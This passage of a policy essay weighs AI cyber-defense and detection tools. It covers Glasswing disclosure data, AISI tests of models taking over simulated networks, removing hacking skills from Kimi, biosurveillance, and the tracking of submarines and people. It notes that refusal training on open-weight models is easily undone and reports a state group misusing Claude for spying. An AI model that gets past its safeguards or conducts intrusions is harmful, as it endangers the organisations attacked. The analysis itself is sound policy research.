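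The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Each had averaged 29 a month, and the estimated increase was about 36 a month. The added disclosures were substantive. High-impact vulnerabilities, which let an attacker do the most damage, rose about two and a half times. Vulnerabilities that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that crash a program.

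Two details suggest that the firms were finding new flaws rather than clearing out old reports. The typical time between registering a vulnerability and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, but clearing a backlog would have made it longer. The firms' own staff also went from finding about four vulnerabilities per firm per month to finding 32.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese companies that weren't in the project at its launch, disclosures rose by only about 40%. Part of the difference is timing, because that comparison has to stop in May, before some of the 26 may have gained access, and the increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at about 27% and then 68%. But the 26 companies could also use the best public American models, which Chinese firms could not. Mosk tries to separate the effect of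 Mythos Preview from that of Anthropic's public models and finds that the Mythos Preview effect remains. Still, "more than doubled" is best read as the advantage over firms using weaker AI, which he acknowledges, and not as the effect of having AI at all.

The increase in reports doesn't seem to have slowed the firms' fixes. Mosk checks this using flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes reports to vendors and records when they ship a fix. The firms fixed these as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that companies have already fixed. Anthropic reported in May that the project had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that progress was now limited by the work of verifying, disclosing and patching them. Mosk estimates about 470 extra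 disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, they would take almost two years to publish ten thousand, so his data may not include the backlog.

### Did the extra discoveries stop any attacks?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards the share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

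The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit fell mostly because more vulnerabilities were published. If a group of firms publishes 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6%, even though no attacks were prevented. Something similar happened in practice, as the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive, not established.

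If firms were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers are already using when the public learns about them) should eventually fall. The number didn't change, but it is too early to conclude much. The 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see in six months. Attackers had also probably developed most of the ones they used between April and September before the project started.

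The comparison with China is also weak on this question because attacks on Chinese products come to light much later, typically 175 days after publication, compared with no delay for the Glasswing firms. In the period Mosk studies, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. He therefore repeats the analysis with the 26 other large companies. The exploited share falls by a similar proportion over three months, but not significantly over one month.

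The data show that publishing many more vulnerabilities didn't set off a wave of attacks. This matters because every disclosure also informs attackers, and a standard scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the new vulnerabilities as dangerous as the old ones. But the counts are so small that Mosk can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate rise or fall. He also can't see whether customers installed the patches, and a patch doesn't protect customers who don't install it.

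The project also changed what independent researchers did. Many of them earn money by reporting flaws to vendors, and they now had to compete with company staff who had a much better tool. Mosk follows 7,237 outside researchers who had reported at least one vulnerability in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The effect on each person is small, about one fewer vulnerability reported in the Glasswing firms' code every two years even among researchers who had specialized in it, and some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Still, giving a tool to a few companies can help others, as human experts move to code that the model hasn't searched.

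### What attackers stand to gain

In all of this, attackers didn't have Mythos Preview. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest what they could do with a similar model. AISI has models try to take over simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

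By December AISI needed a harder test. Its Zero Energy range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

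AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which public users can't do, so these results don't mean that anyone can now break into a bank for $50. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A model that trips an alarm in a real company might get no further, but many small organizations have nobody watching their networks either.

The low cost may matter more than the skill, because attackers in Mosk's data exploit very few of the vulnerabilities available to them. By October 2026, they had exploited about 2.4% of those published between January 2024 and March 2026 at the Glasswing firms, and 1.5% at most other companies. Mosk thinks they may have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. The number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures,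 so a growing stock of working exploits is going unused. If cheap AI agents end the shortage of skilled attackers, the extra disclosures of 2026, harmless so far, could become dangerous for anyone who never installed the patches.

The National Academies consultation forecasts that AI will favor attackers in the near term, because the steps of an attack are easy to combine and automate, while defensive work involves many people and systems. In the longer term, it forecasts that AI will help defenders more, because defenders can see inside their networks and attackers mostly can't. Software that continuously looks for weaknesses, patches them and watches for intruders would improve as it learned more about the network it protects. This forecast is based on reasoning about which tasks AI can speed up, and there isn't yet much data to test it on. It is compatible with Mosk's results, which come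 from a period when one side had the better model.

### How quickly attacks follow

In Mosk's data, 57% of the Glasswing firms' exploited vulnerabilities were already under attack on the day of publication. Only earlier discovery would help prevent the first attacks on these, because a patch issued after disclosure comes too late. For most other companies the share was 41%, and the typical delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 17 days. A customer who installed every patch within two weeks would therefore have been ahead of about half the attacks on those companies' products. The real figure is probably a bit lower, since attacks often begin before anyone notices them.

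AI is likely to shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Landolt and colleagues cite work showing that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. This threatens a long-standing practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it about 90 days to prepare a fix. The practice relies on attackers being unlikely to find the flaw on their own during that time and needing a while to build an exploit after the patch appears, and AI makes both assumptions unsafe.

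The most public test so far came in October 2026, when researchers using AI found two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, had gone unnoticed for years and could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. OpenAI emphasized that frontier AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

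Finding the flaws first was a real achievement, but it did not ensure that they were fixed before attackers tried to exploit them. Word leaked before the patches were ready, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes came out, and that mass activity began shortly afterwards. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Website owners around the world took their sites offline while they prepared to update. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that this was a precaution and not evidence that anyone had hacked them.

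The attackers were less successful than people had feared. By October 26 they had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). It's hard to say how much of this was due to the emergency response and how much to luck. If a criminal group with a similar model had found the same flaws first, there would have been no patch to install and no warning to disconnect. The episode is therefore a reasonable argument for letting defenders search first, and also for doing everything after the search much faster.

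### Can developers remove the attack skill and keep the defense?

If developers could train a model to find and fix flaws but not to exploit them, much of the disagreement about cyber capabilities would go away. The Chinese company Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had helped British and American government testers with exploits and other attack work without refusing, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

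Removing the material eliminated 9.5 points of the 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The rest most likely came from the model getting better at programming and reasoning in general, as Mythos Preview had. Much of the skill needed to repair code also helps in breaking it.

The score also doesn't measure whether Moonshot preserved the model's defensive abilities. Checking that would require a second test of how well the model finds and patches vulnerabilities, with and without the removed material. If both scores fell by a tenth, Moonshot would only have made a slightly worse model. If the patching score held steady, it would have found a modest way to favor defenders, and other developers should copy it.

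It may be possible to partly separate defensive capabilities from offensive ones. A crash is enough to confirm that a memory-safety flaw exists, so a defender doesn't always need a finished exploit. Programmers fixing code also have little use for skills such as hiding inside a network or moving from one machine to another. But without exploits, defenders would find it harder to tell which bugs are serious, as the FreeBSD case showed, and a company with hundreds of reports needs to know which to fix first. Security testers who simulate attacks would lose even more.

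Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people with the weights can often easily undo training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, the testers got past the occasional refusal just by asking again. Leaving material out of training is probably harder to reverse, since the model has no hidden skill to recover. But a determined group could collect the missing material and train the model on it, so the method is more promising against amateurs than against a government.

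### How long does the head start last?

The most useful measure of the head start is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, because attackers can use open-weight models without being monitored. AISI tested two open-weight models from 2026 and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

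If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and AISI's measurements cover earlier models. Attackers could also get such a model sooner by stealing it.

A head start of four to seven months is short compared with the time companies take to fix software flaws. Before Project Glasswing, the firms that later got access typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. At that pace, a flaw found on the first day of a four-month head start would leave customers a little over a week to install the patch before attackers had an equivalent tool. A flaw found in the second month would still be unpatched when attackers got the tool. A seven-month head start would leave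 much more time, so a dispute about whether early access is worthwhile may come down to a few months' difference in the head start.

Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When it announced the June expansion, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them, and deploying the patched software. That is sensible, because a head start helps defenders only if they use it to patch.

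Defensive tools also leave room for restraint, because defenders benefit from a head start. In the worked example, they gain a great deal from a period in which attackers don't have the tool, and nothing from a general release. So the better argument for defense supports a slower public release, but not withholding the model from defenders. It also doesn't settle whether to build a stronger model in the first place, since attackers will eventually copy that one too and end the defenders' head start.

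### Companies and countries without access

Everyone outside Project Glasswing had to defend themselves with weaker tools, though some benefited anyway. Chinese users of Windows or Linux can install the same patches as everyone else, and outside researchers who stopped examining the Glasswing firms' code reported more flaws elsewhere, including a few more in Chinese products. But the routers and phones that Chinese companies sell worldwide did not receive a comparable search.

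Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control because it allocates an important technology along geopolitical lines, even though a private company imposed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a country whose enemies attack with frontier models, and whose own defenders can't get them because of price, infrastructure or another state's decision, is in the same position as a poorly funded organization with old computers. Current access doesn't fully solve the problem, because the supplier or its government can withdraw it. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, expects a similar divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't, so the gap will also exist within rich countries.

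The excluded governments have to think about attack as well as defense. The same model that Google uses to search its own code could search the code of Huawei or TP-Link. Chinese officials can't check whether an American agency is doing that during the head start. Calling the program "defensive security work" doesn't reassure them, for the same reasons that Soviet planners didn't take McNamara's word about interceptors. Americans have the same problem with China. Its rules require companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a government ministry within two days, and outsiders can't see whether the government helps fix them or keeps some for its own use.

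Sharing patches would help Chinese defenders a little. Sharing the model would help them more, but it would also give a strong attack tool to a government that many American officials regard as their main opponent in cyberspace. Mosk leaves open whether excluded countries will respond by building their own defensive models. China is well placed to do so, and a Chinese model able to protect Huawei's software could also find flaws in Microsoft's.

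## Are disease surveillance and anomaly detection safe to treat as purely defensive?

Some disease surveillance and anomaly detection tools deserve an exemption from limits on AI because they are defensive, but similar methods can also find things that a country or a person has good reason to hide. These tools seem to be the strongest candidates for an exemption, since someone who detects an outbreak or an intruder learns only that something bad is already happening. Tools that find software flaws, by contrast, serve attackers as well as defenders.

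### Early warning from sewage

People with a viral infection often shed the virus into the toilet, sometimes before they feel ill. Biosurveillance programs collect sewage at treatment plants, extract the genetic material and sequence it, which produces billions of short fragments called reads. Software compares each read with a library of known genomes. If the share of reads matching a particular flu strain keeps doubling, that strain is probably spreading. The software can also flag reads that match nothing in the library, or an unidentified sequence that becomes more common every week. Laboratories can do the same with swabs from patients or travelers.

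Britain's PRISM program covers the sewage of about 25 million people in England. It tests for known pathogens such as norovirus and flu, and also sequences samples without deciding in advance what to look for, according to *Sewage detectives* (2026), a post by UKHSA, the country's public health agency. CASPER, an American network, does this untargeted sequencing on a larger scale. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents its public dataset of 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which together serve 13 million people.

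A truly new virus may not resemble anything in the reference library. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) warns that standard methods can systematically miss variants very different from the reference genomes. AI may help detect them. *METAGENE-1* (2025) introduces a model that learned what genetic material in sewage usually looks like from over 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code. Researchers could adapt it to classify pathogens or to track how quickly a type of sequence is growing.

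The most worrying case is a deliberately modified virus. Its genome must contain a junction where a stretch that matches the original virus meets one that doesn't, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* describes software that looks for sequencing reads that cross such a junction. In simulations, the software flagged only 1.2% of reads from a modified virus, because most don't cross the junction, so the method needs a great deal of sequencing. The team estimated that a system costing about $1.5 million a year would typically raise an alert once 0.2% of the people it covers had caught the virus, which is 2,000 people in a city of a million. The estimate assumes that people shed the new virus as they shed the COVID-19 virus, which may be unusually easy to find in sewage.

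Speed matters too. SecureBio Detection (2026), as the Observatory now calls itself, reports that its fastest detection of measles took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying health officials. It thinks it could eventually reach three days with much more money. Suppose 2,000 people have caught a new virus when workers collect the sample that reveals it, and the total doubles every four days. About 6,700 people will have caught it after seven days, compared with about 3,400 after three.

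### Why most alarms are false

Anomaly detection works on many kinds of data. The software scores each new event by how far it departs from the normal pattern in past data, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. For example, if an accountant's computer normally sends a few megabytes a day to three servers, the software would flag it for sending 40 gigabytes abroad at 3 a.m. The method can catch attacks nobody has seen before. But most unusual events are harmless, and attacks are rare.

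Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check them all. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and it applies to any search for something rare.

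Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 9%. Adding a second check that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would raise it to about half, because both checks would flag about 98 attacks and 100 harmless events.

The Observatory's software uses a version of this trick by requiring two sightings of the same junction. In 35 billion pairs of reads, it found 12,000 suspicious junctions when it required one sighting and 14 when it required two. Thirteen of the 14 were false alarms, and the other was an engineered sequence from a harmless laboratory tool. Eight of the false alarms came from a common sequencing error that fuses gut viruses with bacterial material. This error can produce the same junction more than once, so requiring a second sighting didn't remove them.

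AI can also do some of the checking. SecureBio Detection's reviewers were struggling to keep up with the flagged reads, so the group now gives those reads to frontier models, along with a database search tool and clear instructions. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%.

A detector that goes off nearly all the time is not very informative. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3% of air samples contained the COVID-19 virus, and that these results did not significantly track other measures of it. Influenza A appeared in only 17.2% of samples, and its rises and falls closely matched national figures from clinics.

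False alarms matter for policy because the harm they do depends on the response. In a sewage laboratory, a false alarm wastes some of a scientist's time. The same error rate would be intolerable if every alarm led to an arrest or a missile strike.

### What an attacker could gain from outbreak detection

Learning that a disease is spreading doesn't help anyone spread it. But the Observatory has kept its detection code private because someone could use it to design a virus that the software would miss. It also left the names of the viruses off a chart comparing how well the software detects each one. This secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the code or running it on their own samples. Even with the code, an attacker would gain only a way to hide, which is far less than a working exploit provides.

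A government considering a biological weapon has to worry that the disease will reach its own people, and good surveillance might ease that worry. Missile shields raised a similar problem by making it safer to attack. But surveillance doesn't stop infections by itself, so the attacker would also need vaccines or drugs that its target lacked. Stockpiles of secret vaccines therefore deserve much more suspicion than sewage sampling. Publishing surveillance data, as CASPER does, also lets other countries share the benefit.

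Outbreak detection would be easy to exempt from limits on AI because it doesn't depend much on the most powerful models. Its main constraints are the number of sampling sites, the cost of sequencing and the days it takes to process a sample. Britain is spending £3 million on the next phase of PRISM, a tiny sum by the standards of AI development. In March 2026, existing models already did most of the routine review for SecureBio Detection. A pause in training stronger models would therefore do little harm to biosurveillance, and anyone who cites disease detection as a reason to race to build them should explain what the next model would add.

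Anthropic (2026) recommends in a June policy framework that governments fund disease surveillance that works without specifying in advance which pathogen to look for. It proposes this in addition to testing and reporting duties for AI developers rather than as a substitute, which seems right.

### Hunting for the next pandemic virus

Sewage monitoring mostly finds viruses that are already infecting people. Some scientists want to find dangerous viruses earlier, in wild animals. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched a program for this, DEEP VZN, in October 2021, with a budget of up to $125 million over five years. According to USAID's call for applicants, *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), the program would sample wildlife, livestock and people in about 12 countries, at places such as caves, farms and markets, to look for unknown viruses in three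 families, which include the coronaviruses and the relatives of Ebola and Nipah. Scientists would then assess whether each virus could infect people and cause a pandemic, and publish the results so that others could develop vaccines and drugs.

The protective purpose was sincere, and virus field research has had some success. *Virus Field Research* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, cites a 2016 paper warning that SARS-like bat viruses could cause another outbreak. The review concludes that this research helps people respond to outbreaks and has some power to predict them, but that its effect on prevention is hard to establish.

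One reason for doubt is the number of viruses still undiscovered. USAID's earlier program, PREDICT, found 958 new viruses between 2009 and 2020. USAID's call for applicants cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry 1.67 million undiscovered ones, so PREDICT's total is equal to about 0.06% of that number. Sampling the riskiest animals works better than sampling at random, but it would have to work far better to have a good chance of finding the next pandemic virus.

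Collecting viruses also creates two dangers that sewage sampling mostly avoids. Fieldworkers or laboratory staff could catch a virus that would otherwise never have reached people, and a published ranking of viruses by pandemic potential would help a malicious group choose a weapon. A skilled laboratory might then be able to build the virus from its published genome without a physical sample.

U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, from a group that campaigns on the issue, quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, as saying that such programs have no practical civilian benefits and are useful only for discovering and assessing biological weapons. GAO's evidence on outbreak response suggests that this is too strong. But even a small chance of a very large disaster would be enough reason to oppose DEEP VZN.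 Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist whose laboratory started the Nucleic Acid Observatory, was also a prominent critic of virus hunting. He could consistently support sewage sequencing and oppose virus hunting, because sequencing sewage shows what is already spreading, while DEEP VZN would have added to the list of viruses that someone could spread.

Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's administrator in December 2021 to shut down DEEP VZN, the agency's virus-hunting program. According to BMJ Group, whose journal later revealed the shutdown, members of both parties criticized DEEP VZN, and USAID told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was ending the program, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Senator Jim Risch had blocked the funding, and said in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that the risks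 far outweighed the benefits. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that the program had received about 10% of its money and had not begun field work.

DEEP VZN is a rare case of officials stopping a program because it might help cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. They stopped it even though USAID had promoted it, less than two years into a pandemic that had killed millions, as a way to "detect, prevent and respond" to biological threats. The pandemic probably hurt the program as much as it helped, since nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as its cause.

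Deliberately altering viruses to learn what makes them spread is riskier, because the experiment may create a virus more dangerous than those found in nature. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that a later GAO review found that high-risk research had improved scientific understanding, but also found disagreement about its practical benefits.

PREDICT's researchers released a public tool that ranks newly discovered animal viruses by how likely they are to spread to people. A much better AI version would help vaccine makers decide which viruses to work on, but it would also help an attacker choose one. Developers could reasonably treat such a model more like DEEP VZN than like a sewage monitor.

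### Watching a network

Network intrusion detection is a strong candidate for an exemption. The owner watches its own computers, and an alarm usually leads someone to disconnect a machine or reset a password. Corsi and colleagues point out that attackers can use a copy of the detector to practice looking normal, so the tool has some offensive value. But attackers still need a way in, and they must avoid tripping other alarms.

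Better AI would probably help more with detecting network intrusions than with monitoring sewage for disease. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network in a little over five hours, with nobody watching for intruders. A security team that takes two days to investigate an alarm would be far too late to stop an attack that fast. Anthropic's framework recommends that governments spread good practice in using AI to detect and repair breaches within minutes or hours.

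Monitoring can also make restraint easier to enforce, because a limit on how customers may use a model means little if the company can't tell when they break it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that suspicious activity it had noticed on its own service was a spying campaign that used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and banned the accounts.

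Anomaly detection is harder to call defensive when it runs on someone else's network. US Cyber Command sends teams to look for intruders on foreign networks at the host government's invitation. Searching those networks uninvited would be espionage, even with the same software and purpose.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country's missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive a first strike mainly because its rivals can't find them. Finding them means picking out a faint, unusual signal from a lot of ordinary data, such as the sound of one submarine in a noisy ocean. An anomaly detector could help, and a country that could find all of its rival's hidden weapons might be able to destroy them before the rival could retaliate.

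The political scientist Keir Lieber doubted that technology drives war in the way offense-defense theory predicts, but in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), he and Daryl Press argue that the computer revolution is making nuclear weapons harder to protect. Accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better sensors threaten weapons that rely on concealment. Countries can now combine more kinds of sensors, watch for longer, see finer detail and send data to commanders more quickly. One of Lieber and Press's examples is North Korea, a small country where satellites and drones could watch many of the roads that missile trucks would use.

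False alarms protect the hidden missiles at first. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers among a million similar trucks, and a rival's radar recognizes 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the ordinary trucks for them. The rival would get about 10,100 possible targets, far more than it could attack. But a second sensor that is just as good and makes unrelated mistakes would reduce the list to about 200, including 98 of the 100 launchers. The United States and Russia have each deployed over a thousand long-range warheads, enough to attack every target on that list. The other two launchers would survive, and a modest missile shield might stop what they fired.

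An attacker has to strike mobile launchers soon after finding them, because they move. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 kilometers an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometers. If the warhead lands ten minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometers, and the attacker needs about four warheads to cover the area. After 30 minutes, the attacker needs about 36. Roads make the search easier and forests make it harder, but even this rough estimate suggests that processing images 20 minutes sooner could matter more than having a better image.

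AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the research organization RAND argues that new technology will improve deception too. If the country in the example builds 1,000 decoys that fool both sensors, the list of targets grows from about 200 to nearly 1,200. Submarines can also change where and when they patrol. Which side will gain more is uncertain and probably differs between a large ocean and a small country.

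But uncertainty may not reassure anyone. Geist and Andrew Lohn wrote in a 2018 RAND report that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals think AI can do as on what it can actually do. A country that only suspects its submarines can be detected may build more of them or put its missiles on higher alert.

Governments already use AI in related work. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was secretly researching AI that could spot preparations for a nuclear launch and track mobile launchers. In December 2023, the American, British and Australian defense ministers announced that they would use shared AI algorithms on patrol aircraft to process sounds from floating underwater microphones. In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling for Maven, its system for picking out possible targets in images and other data, to nearly $1.3 billion. None of this proves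 that the United States can reliably track Russian or Chinese nuclear forces, though a government that could would have strong reason to keep it secret.

All of these programs have a protective rationale. Warning of a North Korean launch could save a city, and tracking submarines protects merchant ships from torpedoes. The location of the sensors can help outsiders judge their purpose. Microphones along a busy shipping route mostly threaten submarines that come to attack ships, while those outside a rival's missile submarine base threaten the rival's ability to retaliate. But once the software exists, its owner can move it from one place to the other without anyone noticing.

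### Watching people

Governments can also look for unusual behavior in a population. If one person in 10,000 in a country of 100 million is planning violence, the detector from the earlier example would flag 9,900 of the plotters and about a million innocent people. A government might decide to question or detain them all. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analyzed a police app from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The app was part of a system that treated behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious.

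Disease surveillance can move toward monitoring individuals if officials shrink the area they sample. In November 2025 SecureBio Detection found mumps in sewage downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine used outside the United States, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler, though nobody could tell which one. The network's first detection of measles also came from a single case among more than a million people, so sewage can carry information about one person. If the sample came from a building with 50 residents, officials could identify that person by testing everyone.

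Some customers already want sewage monitored in smaller areas. The University of Auckland's *What we could know about what you do in the loo* (2025) reports that a private company monitored opioid use in Detroit neighborhoods of fewer than 7,000 people, and that some American prisons have hired companies to test their sewage for the COVID-19 virus. It warns that police or immigration authorities could use such data to punish people. According to the magazine Distillations, Australian law enforcement agencies study sewage to see whether drug crackdowns have changed drug use. Scientists have also used DNA in sewage to show the variety of ethnic ancestries in a city. Britain plans to explore sampling at hospitals and transport hubs. This makes sense for catching outbreaks early, but it also makes it more important to decide who may see the results.

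### Deciding what to exempt

Whether a detection tool is defensive depends mostly on what it detects. An alarm about a spreading virus, an intruder or a missile in flight takes away an attacker's surprise. But a tool can also locate a submarine that a rival needs for its own safety, or find a new virus with pandemic potential, which is a possible weapon. Using the word "detection" for all of these obscures the difference between them.

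Safety also depends on who acts on an alarm and what they can do. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it. Launch detection is about as defensive as a military tool can be, but a policy of automatic retaliation would have made this system extremely dangerous. Similarly, a sewage sample that goes only to a health department is safer than the same sample shared with immigration police.

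A regulator should ask what the data would reveal to someone who stole them or used them for another purpose. Health agencies can reduce this risk by sampling large areas, deleting human DNA and publishing only the rest. A list of people who behave oddly or a map of mobile launchers is much harder to make harmless, because the sensitive information is the reason for collecting it.

| Tool | Exempt from limits? | Conditions |
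|---|---|---|
| Sequencing sewage for outbreaks | Yes | Large sampling areas, results for health purposes only, no analysis of human DNA |
| Network intrusion detection | Yes | Only on networks whose owners have agreed to it |
| Detecting missiles after launch | Yes | People confirm an alarm before anyone responds |
| Collecting or altering dangerous viruses | No | Independent review of safety and of what to publish |
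| Tracking missile submarines and mobile launchers | No | Limits on where and how countries search |
| Flagging individuals in a population | No | Specific legal grounds and a way to appeal |

These conditions are easier to check for some tools than for others. Anyone can compare a published set of sewage data with hospital records, but an anomaly detector's code may look much the same whether it searches for hackers or submarines. Inspectors would learn more from its input data and from the people who receive its alarms.

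An exemption should also cover only the detection tool, not the general-purpose model behind it. The frontier models that help SecureBio Detection review suspicious sequences can do many other things, some of them dangerous. A regulator could let the group keep using those models in its laboratory while limiting other people's access to them and their developers' freedom to train stronger ones.

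## What do AI companies and governments conclude from the defensive argument?

OpenAI warned in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of August 27, 2026, that hospitals, water treatment plants and the internet itself would face far more AI-enabled attacks within months, and asked for tools and money to protect them. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry must slow down so that protection has time to keep up. The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

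All three start from roughly the same premise, that dangerous AI capabilities are coming whatever any single developer does, so people need protection from them. No policy follows from that premise without a further assumption, for example about how quickly attackers catch up or whether rivals would also slow down.

### Release the tools to everyone

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concludes that developers should release cyber capabilities widely. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more of the chips that run AI, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before release. They may also gain more from AI, because skilled and well-funded teams can already break into any organization by traditional means, while defenders are losing and have a strong motive to adopt anything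 that helps. He adds that criminals have had wide access to AI that helps them trick people for a few years, and it hasn't transformed crime.

Saxe still wants developers to monitor closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and to block abuse. But he thinks these models should offer cyber skills to everyone. He expects attackers to avoid them and use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind and which nobody monitors. In that case, restricting closed models would take good tools from defenders and very little from attackers.

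Some capable attackers do use monitored models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-backed group using its models. But the case also supports Saxe's argument, because Anthropic could not have noticed or banned them if the group had used an open-weight model.

He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, although he grants that attackers could use them unseen. He fears that otherwise models under the indirect control of the Chinese government will run commands on servers throughout the democratic world. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns dependence on a foreign supplier and would apply even if AI gave defenders no advantage.

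A tool can help far more defenders than attackers and still lead to more attacks. Suppose a few criminal gangs have enough skilled people to attack 500 of 100,000 organizations a year, so each organization faces a 0.5% risk. A company then releases a tool that makes half of the organizations safe and lets the gangs attack ten times as many. The gangs now attack 5,000 of the 50,000 unprotected organizations, whose risk rises to 10%. If the gangs attack each victim once a year, the number of attacks would fall below 500 only if more than 99.5% of organizations adopted the tool.

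The example understates the benefit to defenders, since one patch to a popular program can protect thousands of organizations that don't use the tool themselves. And if Saxe is right that criminals will soon get an equivalent, withholding the tool from everyone only postpones the attacks. The delay helps only if defenders have the tool in the meantime and use it.

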